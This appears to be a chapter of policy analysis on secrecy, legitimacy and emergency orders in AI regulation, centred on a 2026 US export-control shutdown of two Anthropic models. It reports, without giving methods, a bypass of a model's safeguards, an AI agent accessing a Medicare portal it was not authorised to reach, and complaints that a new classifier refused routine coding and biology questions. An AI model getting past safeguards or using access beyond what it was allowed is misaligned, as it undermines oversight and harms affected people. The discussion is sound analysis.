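On 5 June 2013 the Guardian published one of the orders, which it had obtained from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. In a poll that month by Pew Research Center and the Washington Post, 56 per cent of Americans thought it acceptable for the NSA to track phone records to investigate terrorism, while 41 per cent did not. In Pew's later polls, approval of the government's collection of telephone and internet data fell from 50 per cent in July 2013 to 40 per cent in January 2014.

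The National Security Agency's (NSA) bulk collection of Americans' phone records lost much of its official justification. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that section 215 of the Patriot Act did not authorise the programme. The next month Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended bulk collection, required the NSA to use specific search terms to request records, and made the government review the secret surveillance court's major rulings for publication.

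Much of this supports Sagar. Judges and legislators had known for years about the collection of Americans' telephone records, but the law changed only after Snowden's leak. Leaking is an imprecise remedy, though. Snowden also took material about many foreign intelligence operations unrelated to those records.

The government could have published its interpretation of section 215 of the Patriot Act in 2006 without naming a suspect. Officials argued that this would have warned terrorists to avoid the telephone. That argument had some force, but Congress later debated and passed a replacement openly, so at least some such programmes could operate under publicly known rules. An AI regulator might similarly decide in secret that a general power over exports, for example, also lets it control who may use a model within the country. It could publish that interpretation and still keep every test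 result confidential.

### Does openness win acceptance?

The telephone case cannot show whether people would have accepted the programme if the government had been open about it from the start. Experiments on smaller decisions suggest that openness helps less reliably than its advocates hope.

In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), the Swedish political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht and three colleagues gave people invented accounts of how representatives in schools had reached a decision. The accounts varied in how much of the process people could see and whether the representatives explained the decision. Openness could make people more willing to accept the procedure, but a careful explanation after a closed meeting usually worked as well as opening the meeting. Full openness did better only when the discussion came close to a democratic ideal, with participants listening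 to one another and arguing on the merits.

The Dutch researcher Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen found that openness can reduce trust in government. For *Linking transparency, knowledge and citizen trust in government* (2012), he sent participants to a website with either full or restricted information about the minutes of local council meetings. Those who saw more information rated the council as less competent than people who saw none, and those who saw the restricted version thought the council less honest. *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (2013), which he wrote with three colleagues, reports matching series of three experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea. The effects on trust were weak and sometimes negative in both countries, and the negative effect was much stronger in South Korea.

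These results are mixed partly because the experiments disclosed different things. De Fine Licht's participants responded well to reasons, while Grimmelikhuijsen's saw the messy details of a council's work and may have judged it accurately. An AI regulator might therefore gain more acceptance by publishing a clear written explanation than by releasing a recording of its officials arguing. A heavily censored report could make it look dishonest. But none of these experiments involved a national security order, and school boards and councils rarely claim that the facts are too dangerous to publish.

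### The Medicare portal

Companies can also be slow to inform the public and its government. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access was discovered in August, notice was given in September, and a hearing was held in October.

The two gaps before the notice raise different problems. If nobody knew of the access before August, the first gap was a failure of monitoring, not secrecy, because someone has to know a secret to keep it. During the second gap, from discovery to notice, somebody knew about the access but the people who depended on the portal did not, so for them it was a deep secret.

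A short delay in disclosing that an AI agent has accessed a system can be reasonable. Investigators need to establish what the agent reached and close the route it used, and an early statement may be wrong. But they could still say early on when the access happened, which system it affected and that the investigation is continuing. None of this would tell anyone how to repeat it. A government that learns late also has to explain a delay it may not have caused, and the public may not distinguish between the government's delay and someone else's.

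### Sorting the facts of one order

A government can sort the facts behind its own decisions in the same way. Suppose an agency's testers find that a model can exploit an unpatched flaw in software that water companies use, and an informant reports that a criminal group is trying to get access to the model. The agency orders the developer to withdraw the model from customers for 60 days. It could divide the facts as follows.

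| Fact | Who learns it, and when | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The order exists, which model it covers and what the developer must do | The public, at once | Customers will notice the withdrawal anyway |
| The statute, the agency's reading of it, the responsible official and the route of appeal | The public, at once | None of this helps an attacker |
| The general type of danger and the date the order expires | The public, at once | People can plan, and can ask questions if the agency extends the order |
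| What the agency is withholding, on what grounds and until when | The public, at once | The remaining secrets stay shallow |
| A summary of the tests and the developer's objections | The public, after the water companies install the fix | Earlier details could point to the flaw |
| Officials' contacts with rival developers about the order | The committee at once, the public by a fixed date | Outsiders can check for favouritism |
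| The code that exploits the flaw and the arrangements for storing the weights | A cleared committee and any reviewing judge | Publication would help attackers and thieves |
| What the informant reported | A cleared committee, without the informant's name | The committee can judge the evidence without knowing the source |

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar rule for records of important decisions about AI. A supervisor reads the full record and the public reads a summary. Whoever withholds something from the summary must explain why and state for how long. The existence of a record can never be classified, even if its content is.

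Disclosing even the items in the first rows carries some risk. If the agency announces a cyber danger, criminals may start looking for the flaw the next day. A delay of a few days might be justified while the software's maker prepares a fix, and it would meet most of Pozen's conditions for a tolerable deep secret. The delay should end automatically, because an agency that must decide each week whether to reveal its own order will easily find a reason to wait.

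The committee's majority may still protect the government, as Sagar objects. Letting any member say publicly that they object to an order, without revealing why, would partly address this. Wyden could give only a vague warning about a secret reading of the law, but here the legal reasoning would already be public, so people would at least know that a member's objection was about the evidence.

If the danger were biological, the agency could never publish some of the test results, because no fix would make them safe to release. The public would then have to judge the order almost entirely by the law, the procedure and the people who checked the evidence.

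## What do emergency orders do to legitimacy?

An emergency order is a binding measure that officials issue quickly, outside the ordinary procedure, because they believe a threat is urgent. They skip hearings, consultation and published criteria, which take time but earn throughput legitimacy. People then have to accept the order because of its purpose, at least until someone explains it. The American order against two Anthropic models in June 2026 was the first large test of one on frontier AI, but scholars have argued about emergency powers for much longer.

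### Speed and limits

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the American legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that courts and legislatures should largely defer to the executive in an emergency, because it can act within hours. Judges work slowly and seldom see the intelligence, and a legislature needs a majority to act. Posner and Vermeule accept that the executive will sometimes be wrong, but they doubt that a judge with less information would be wrong less often. They also doubt the common claim that emergency powers work like a ratchet, with each crisis leaving the state permanently stronger.

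In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Posner and Vermeule argue that politics restrains presidents more than law does. A president needs people to believe his motives are good, but a president with bad motives would also claim to have good ones. To be believed, he has to do something that a president with bad motives would be less willing to do. He could publish evidence, give political opponents a role or limit his own powers in advance.

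John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino put more weight on legal limits in *The Law of the Exception* (2004). They start from the Roman republic, where the consuls could appoint a dictator at the Senate's request. He had sweeping powers for at most six months, but he didn't decide whether there was an emergency, and his job was to restore the normal constitution, not change it. Modern democracies rarely use the emergency clauses in their constitutions. Instead, their legislatures usually pass ordinary statutes that give the executive special powers, and those statutes can stay in force and in use long after the crisis.

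Nomi Claire Lazar argues in *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009) that normal morality applies even in an emergency. Safety may outweigh a right for a time, but the right still counts, so officials have to justify overriding it and can be held responsible later.

Posner and Vermeule's argument is weaker for AI than for war, because it relies on the executive knowing more than anyone who might check its power. With a frontier model, the developer usually knows more than the government, and outside researchers may know nearly as much. But a developer has a financial reason to play down a danger, and if officials wait for proof that a model can help attack a power grid, someone may use it in an attack before they act.

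Together these theories suggest five tests for an emergency order: whether a law authorised it, whether officials gave reasons, whether it was proportionate to the danger, whether it had a time limit, and whether anyone could appeal. Posner and Vermeule would care much less than the others about legal authorisation and appeals, but giving reasons matters even on their account.

### Support in a crisis

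An order that fails these tests may still be popular at first. In a 1970 study of American presidents from Truman to Johnson, the political scientist John Mueller found that approval ratings tended to rise after a sudden, dramatic international event that directly involved the president, and then to fall back. This is known as the rally effect. In Gallup's polls, approval of George W. Bush rose from 51 per cent just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to 90 per cent about two weeks later. By mid-March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq, it had fallen to 58 per cent.

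One explanation for the rally is patriotism. Richard Brody, another political scientist, thought the behaviour of opposition leaders mattered more. They often hold back criticism early in a crisis, so the news contains little disagreement and the public hears mainly that the president is coping. If Brody was right, support should fall once the opposition starts to object, and an order that prominent people attack on the first day may produce no rally.

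COVID-19 restrictions affected almost everyone, which gave researchers a chance to study how emergency orders affect legitimacy. Damien Bol and three colleagues (2021) used a survey that was already under way in Western Europe in March and April 2020. People who answered just after their country's lockdown began trusted the government more than people who answered just before it. They were also more satisfied with democracy and more willing to vote for the party in power.

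Dominik Schraff (2021) questioned whether the lockdowns had caused this. In a Dutch survey from March 2020, trust was already rising before the lockdown, and he found no lockdown effect once he accounted for that trend. Trust followed the number of infections instead. People's views of the economy, which normally help to predict trust, mattered less as the virus spread, so Schraff concluded that anxiety was leading people to trust the institutions they had. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues found that trust also rose in Sweden, which had no general lockdown.

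The extra trust did not last. In online surveys by Eurofound, an EU agency, average trust in national governments across the EU fell from 4.6 out of 10 in summer 2020 to 3.9 in early 2021. The United States saw only a small rally. Gallup found that approval of Donald Trump rose from 44 to 49 per cent in March 2020 and fell to 39 per cent by early June, though the protests after the police killing of George Floyd had also begun by then.

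Several things affected how quickly support fell. Daisy Fancourt and two colleagues (2020) followed about 40,000 people in Britain and found that confidence in the government fell in England after newspapers reported in May 2020 that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had travelled across the country during lockdown. Confidence did not fall comparably in Scotland or Wales, where people were rating their own governments. Frederik Jørgensen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 49,116 people in eight Western countries between September 2020 and July 2021. They found that people grew more tired of restrictions as time passed and as the rules became stricter, but less so when deaths were high. Those who became more tired also became more discontented with politics in general and more supportive of protest.

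In experiments with more than 13,000 people in the United States and Denmark, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) found that telling people openly about a vaccine's drawbacks made them less willing to take it but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and did not make people more willing to be vaccinated.

We cannot predict from these studies how people would react to an order against an AI model. Most people knew what a virus was and could follow the daily death count, but almost no one can see a flaw in a model's safeguards. If fear produced the COVID-19 rally, a government that shuts down a model without explaining the danger should expect a smaller rally.

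### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for cyber defence. Anthropic had released an earlier version, Mythos Preview, in April to companies that maintain critical infrastructure.

One week before the June release, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Under the order, developers could voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, and the order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The day after the release, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for stricter rules. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes his demand for mandatory testing by a qualified third party.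 Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block models found too dangerous in such testing, with protection against arbitrary or politically biased decisions.

At 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed online.

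Two weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a selected group. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (Tsai, 2026) collects press reports that the group included more than 100 American agencies and companies, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but only known organisations could use it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable.

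Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after he imposed them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. His letter said Anthropic had committed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane points out that the detailed terms remain undisclosed and that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

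Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it said blocked the reported bypass more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research.

### The case for stopping at once

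The government never published a full explanation, so its case is known only from officials' remarks, press reports and a post by David Sacks, who had recently left his job as White House AI adviser. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks called the export control a reluctant last resort and said the bypass could make a cyber weapon usable.

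This case is stronger than many critics allowed. Fable and Mythos shared an underlying model, so if Fable's safeguards failed badly, the public might get most of the capabilities that Anthropic had thought too risky to release. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Officials abroad had also taken the earlier warnings seriously. Mishcon de Reya notes that Canada's finance minister had called Mythos "the unknown unknown".

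The source of the warning also mattered. It was reportedly Amazon, which stood to lose money if the models went offline because it had invested in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power. At least one Democrat shared the concern. Steptoe reports that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona said on television that he agreed with the Trump administration and that the models' reach into federal and financial systems was very concerning.

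Waiting also risked irreversible harm, such as an attack on a hospital, whereas a model that the government has switched off can come back in a fortnight. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes this reasoning from an export lawyer's point of view, which is that officials who fear that dangerous capabilities are reaching foreigners should stop the access first and judge the technical merits later.

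The argument can be put as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the chance of a serious attack while the models are available, *q* the chance while they are offline, *H* the harm such an attack would do and *C* the cost of the shutdown. The shutdown is worth it if

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*.

Suppose an attack would cost $50 billion and the shutdown $500 million. The shutdown would be justified if it lowered the chance of an attack by more than one percentage point. Officials could justify it even if they thought an attack was unlikely, as long as they thought that taking these two models away would make a difference.

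### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic mainly argued that the shutdown made almost no difference to safety. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had seen a demonstration in which the bypass revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. Anthropic was a party to the dispute, with customers to keep and a reputation to protect. If its account is right, *p* and *q* were nearly equal, and the shutdown added very little safety.

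The company also objected to the standard. It distinguished a narrow bypass, which gets one kind of blocked answer out of a model, from a universal one, which unlocks a whole range of dangerous abilities. The American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before release without finding a universal bypass. Anthropic thought no developer could prevent every narrow bypass, and argued that if a single one were enough to recall a model, nobody could release a new model.

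By 30 June Anthropic had given the same tasks to older and weaker models, including its own Haiku 4.5 and models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, and reported that they could match the results. It also said that the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned that in one case Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. It now acknowledged this, but said every model it tested could do the same.

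Outside evidence mostly supports the company's view of the size of the danger. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report on the bypass, agreed, though she read it at Anthropic's request. More tellingly, Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later thought the document that prompted the alarm was misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities.

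A defender of the order could reply that a sample of harmless results does not show how far a bypass might go, and that officials had to decide on 12 June, before Anthropic had run its comparisons. Mishcon de Reya also saw a tension in Anthropic's position, since the company had advertised an exceptionally powerful model and then called a failure of its safeguards trivial. The two claims are compatible if the bypass reached only a small and ordinary part of what the model could do, but the two sides disagreed about whether it did, and the public could not check.

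### Was there a law behind it?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately and requires no public consultation. Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

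The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions cited in the letter. The first is a regulation about military intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from every country. The government did not explain in the letter which military intelligence uses the models made possible. The second provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

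It is harder to say whether a foreigner who sends a question to a model and gets an answer has received an export. Giving a foreigner the weights would almost certainly count, even inside the United States, because the law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national there as an export to that person's country. But ordinary users never receive the weights. The Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and had said that a technology is not released just because someone could access it. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it.

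Commerce's best reply is probably that access can eventually transfer some of a model's abilities through distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. An expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the program as giving them the source code.

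Rozenshtein suggests another argument Commerce could make, that a model's dangerous answers might themselves count as controlled technology. However, the letter controlled the models, not particular answers. On balance, a statute plausibly supported the order, though the order stretched it a long way, and the legal basis was stronger than it would have been for a ministerial command with no statute behind it.

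### Reasons, proportion, time and appeal

Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials described their evidence only verbally. The government had good reason not to publish a bypass that still worked. But it could have described the kind of threat, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether other companies' models were at risk, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues. The public learned the reasons from a former official's post and leaks.

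A month later, at a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, denied that a phone call had prompted the order. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026), and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that makes such assessments. By Anthropic's account, the centre had thought the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a serious gap, but Kessler did not say in his answer whether the centre had found one.

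Whether the order was proportionate depends on the date. In the first few days, officials could defend a full stop because they had a credible warning and, if Sacks is right, a company that would not withdraw the model. By the second week, outside experts had read the report, and the case for keeping the model from everyone was much weaker. The choice of people to exclude was also strange. Christakis observes that the order excluded a French engineer protecting a hospital but not an American criminal. It even excluded Anthropic's foreign researchers, who might have helped repair the safeguards.

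He attributes this to the limits of the legal tool. American law had no equivalent of a drug recall for AI, so officials who wanted the models offline for everyone used export controls, which apply to foreigners. That makes their aim easier to understand, but Congress wrote that power for a different purpose.

The order had no publicly known end date. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick what would persuade him to lift it, when that would happen, and who in the administration would decide. On 26 June, two weeks in, Anthropic's customers still did not know whether Fable would ever return. The shutdown ended up far shorter than a Roman dictator's six-month term, but unlike that term, it had no announced limit that people could plan around.

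Anthropic had hardly any way to appeal the order. It could apply for a licence or negotiate with Commerce, the department that had issued the order. It could also sue, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the statute that courts normally use to review agencies, so a challenger would have to show that Commerce had broken the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. Kessler told the House that no other department had reviewed the order and that none had to. The letter of 30 June did not promise Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal if Commerce imposed the controls again.

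One customer, the American legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the judge with nothing to decide.

### What users lost

Legion's developers were in Canada, so the order applied to them directly. Business Today (2026) quotes its complaint that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a small company could not recover the ground it lost to competitors. As a plaintiff, Legion had reason to describe its losses in strong terms, and it could still use Opus 4.8. But many businesses had a less obvious form of the same problem. A company might have connected Fable to its sales system or coding tools without recording every connection, and Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find them all before a foreign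 employee's request reached a controlled model by accident.

Contracts did not help much either. Spencer Fane notes that 18 days is longer than the brief failures for which suppliers usually give credits, but may be too short to let a customer cancel. Security teams had a more serious complaint. The open letter argued that the government had taken the best tools away from people who defend computer systems, even though no real risk justified it.

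When Fable returned, its new classifier blocked harmless requests more often, and the system passed these to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users' complaints that the model restricted more coding work and refused basic biology questions. Anthropic had warned that routine programming would suffer at first. Some of the order's harm to users therefore continued after the order ended, and they had no easy way to tell how much of it came from the government's demands and how much from the company's own caution.

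### Allies who had no say

European politicians reacted within hours. In France, Jordan Bardella on the far right called the shutdown a reminder that AI was a matter of national sovereignty. Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left spoke of a digital colony of the United States. A spokesman for the European Commission said the shutdown showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, but added that any measures should not discriminate against partners. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, thought the shutdown disproved assurances that Washington would never cut Europe off from digital services.

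Christakis, who teaches law in Grenoble, thinks this last reading is wrong. Reports suggest that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, and Americans lost access too. This evidence suggests that Washington did not aim the order at Europe. He also warns against replying that Europe is better off without such models, because European banks and hospitals need them to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do.

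Even if the June order was well intended, allied citizens had no say in it, and the US government reportedly did not consult or even warn their governments. Britain's science secretary, Liz Kendall, had already spoken of reducing over-dependence on foreign technology, and Mishcon de Reya argued that the order turned a theoretical risk into a real one. An American legal dispute could now interrupt a British company's work, even if neither government meant the other harm. Allies may therefore accept the United States' right to control exports but still decide that they cannot rely on American technology.

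### Critics who accepted the power

Few of the order's prominent critics opposed all government power to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic said that governments should have this power under a statute, through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". AI Village, a group of security researchers that helped write the open letter, accepted in *On Fable and Export Controls* that states have a right to regulate their companies. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* supported reviewable oversight but objected that the administration had chosen the "least answerable instrument it had". In Easton's terms, these critics withdrew specific support from the order without rejecting government control.

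The American digital rights group EFF fought export controls on encryption in the 1990s and helped establish in court that computer code is speech protected by the First Amendment. It now argues that people need AI tools to express themselves, so withholding the best ones threatens their rights without making them safer. On this view, a better procedure would not answer the objection. The argument is easier to apply to a published program than to a service that a company runs on its own machines and can withdraw at any time.

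Altman was in a more awkward position. Under pressure from the administration, his company, OpenAI, had at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners, and it released them widely on 9 July after officials approved. He described the talks as a "collaborative back and forth" (Fortune, 2026). This is weak evidence that he thought the process fair, because a chief executive who needs approval for his next model is unlikely to criticise the government freely. After the shutdown he also renewed his call for an international system, led by the United States, in which at least Western governments would share standards for AI (Fortune, 2026).

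His case also shows how an emergency order can keep influencing companies after it ends. The June executive order says that developers share their models voluntarily. When Kessler was asked in July how the government could make the next company come forward, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not. Ferejohn and Pasquino worried about emergency powers that remain in ordinary law, and here Commerce influenced a competitor without using the power again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the settlement with Anthropic a fragile truce. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

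### Did the order cost public trust?

No published poll appears to have measured whether the order changed Americans' trust in the government, so the claim that trust fell is an inference. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that ad hoc decisions can erode public trust, but this is an opinion offered without survey evidence. The polls taken before and after June don't show whether trust fell, because CBS News asked different questions in May and September, and Fox News's question about confidence dates from January. Even if a poll had asked the same question both times, the answers would also have reflected the other AI news of that summer.

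Rally theory gives some reason to doubt that the order won the government much support. Security experts attacked it within two days, and members of both parties soon asked for its legal basis, so the early silence that Brody described did not occur. Many people could see that a product had disappeared, though few could see the danger. But the public may have reacted differently from the experts. About two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, and some of them may have been pleased that the government had finally stopped a model, whatever they thought of the letter that did it.

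## Why does lost confidence in a technology make its politics unstable?

Public confidence in a technology can decline for years while policy stays the same, and then policy can change within months. In 1955 Americans expected nuclear power to make electricity almost free, but two decades later they thought it was dangerous. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) used this reversal to argue that policy on a technology is much less stable than long periods of calm suggest.

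They used press coverage, congressional records and regulatory data to follow eight American issues, including pesticides, smoking and car safety, through the twentieth century. They concluded that policy mostly changes slowly but sometimes changes a great deal in a short burst, which can affect policy for decades.

### How a policy monopoly collapses

Political calm usually begins with enthusiasm for a new technology, which helps the companies that sell it and the officials who share their aims get the laws and agencies they want. A small group of officials, legislators and companies then makes most of the decisions, an arrangement that Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. It lasts partly because outsiders think the subject is technical and leave it to experts.

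A policy monopoly depends on the technology's good public image, which can change faster than the facts. A nuclear reactor produces electricity without smoke but also contains material that could make a large area uninhabitable. Baumgartner and Jones found that the public tends to focus on one side of an issue at a time. When attention moves to the danger, the industry has to defend a technology that people recently admired.

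When opponents win, it is usually by taking the issue from the group in charge to another body with power over it, such as a court, a state legislature, a city council or another committee of Congress. Baumgartner and Jones call these bodies venues. A state legislator with no ties to the industry may listen to a complaint that a friendly federal agency has dismissed for years.

Each win for a technology's opponents makes the next one easier. News of a successful lawsuit worsens the technology's image and attracts new opponents, who can then try more venues. This is positive feedback, in which a change causes more change in the same direction. In calmer periods, each side pushes back against the other's moves, so policy stays roughly where it was.

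Distrust of the regulator speeds this up. A trusted regulator can answer a frightening story, but reassurances from a distrusted one may make people more suspicious. Trust is also easier to lose than to gain, as Slovic argued, so the regulator cannot quickly repair its reputation once the attacks begin.

Distrust makes a technology's politics unstable only if somebody takes the complaint to a new venue. *Artificial Debates*, a blog post about populism, predicts that any backlash against AI will come from politicians who see an opportunity and build a movement, rather than from citizens acting spontaneously. The theory is also better at explaining collapses than predicting them. After a policy collapses, it is easy to find earlier signs that its image was getting worse, but policies that survived may have shown similar signs.

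### Small accidents with large effects

The public reaction to an accident often has little to do with how many people it hurts. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) explains this with an idea from communications theory. Most people learn about a hazard from scientists, agencies, journalists, campaigners or friends. Each of these "amplification stations" passes on only some of the information and adds an interpretation. As a result, the public can be much more or much less concerned than experts are. Radon gas inside homes, for example, is a well-documented danger that few people worry about.

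How much an event alarms the public depends largely on what it suggests about the future, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families and friends, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause far more alarm if people conclude that nobody understands the risk or that the managers are incompetent. An event can have high signal value without harming anyone. If a regulator resigns on grounds of conscience, people may conclude that the authorities are hiding something.

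The effects can then spread to people and companies that had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese and ordered its destruction, rival French producers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than a quarter, regardless of who made it. An AI company could lose customers in the same way because of a competitor's accident.

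The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* criticises the theory for never making clear whether the news coverage or the risk itself is amplified. Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, note that comparatively little research examines how amplification leads to wider effects such as boycotts or stricter regulation. In 271,854 American news articles from 2000 to 2021, they found 14 events that stood out from ordinary risk news. Coverage of COVID-19 also reduced coverage of other risks, so an accident may damage a technology's image less if it happens during a bigger crisis.

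### One hundred legislators

Politicians who have privately doubted an industry for years might all abandon it in the same month, and a worse public image does not fully explain why. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) proposed a simple model of such sudden changes, in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Applying the model to legislators illustrates the logic but is not evidence about any real legislature.

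Imagine 100 legislators who have always voted with the AI industry. A legislator who breaks with it loses donations and angers party leaders, but these penalties shrink as more colleagues do the same. Suppose each legislator has a threshold, the number of others who must break with the industry before they will, and that the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one legislator at each. The legislator with a threshold of 0 breaks first, the one with a threshold of 1 follows, then the one with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have defected.

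If a legislator with a threshold of 2 replaces the one with a threshold of 1, the first legislator still defects, but nobody will follow just one colleague, so the process stops there. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the number of defectors falls from 100 to 1.

Granovetter expressed the process as

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

where *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have acted by step *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. After the first defection, *r* is 1 per cent. In the first legislature, 2 per cent of members have a threshold of 1 per cent or lower, so the defections continue. In the second, only 1 per cent do, so they stop.

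Granovetter warned against inferring what people want from what they do. Reporters would probably describe the first legislature as hostile to the industry and the second as loyal except for one eccentric, even though 99 of their 100 members are identical. An industry could likewise mistake a lack of defections for support.

Real politics may be less fragile than this example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences in the group. If one more member of the stalled legislature defects for an unrelated reason, such as a local scandal, the total reaches two and the other 98 follow. Real legislators can also agree to act together or change their minds again, and an accident can lower many of their thresholds at once.

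### The rise and fall of the Atomic Energy Commission

American nuclear power shows how these processes can work over several decades. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly concerned mainly with weapons. In 1954 it opened the technology to private companies and gave the AEC two more jobs, promoting civilian nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker (2000), who was the official historian of the agency that later took over reactor safety, considers these roles incompatible in many respects in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*. He thinks the AEC gradually lost credibility as a regulator because it put its military and promotional work first.

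The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) answered mainly to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. According to Power Magazine, the committee based its decisions on secret testimony that it could reveal or conceal at will. It could catch the AEC's mistakes, but it also wanted more reactors, built faster.

The AEC's two civilian roles came into open conflict in 1956. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison wanted to build an advanced reactor, Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's expert safety committee reported that there was too little information to be confident the reactor could operate there without endangering the public. Before the AEC decided, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC refused to show the experts' report to Michigan's governor, offered it to the Joint Committee only in confidence, and approved construction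 three to one.

In 1966, two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies melted. No radiation escaped, but the accident later inspired the book *We Almost Lost Detroit*.

Congress responded to the dispute in 1957 by requiring public hearings on every reactor and the publication of the safety committee's reports. The AEC disliked these rules but accepted them because the same bill gave the industry government insurance against accidents. Nuclear power was still popular, and press coverage was overwhelmingly favourable. In 1958, National Geographic wrote that atomic energy promised "a vastly different and better tomorrow".

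Nuclear power's image began to change because of nuclear weapons. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, scientists argued publicly about radioactive fallout from bomb tests, and people became more worried about radiation from any source. Local protests helped stop a reactor planned for the middle of New York City and another near the San Andreas fault in California.

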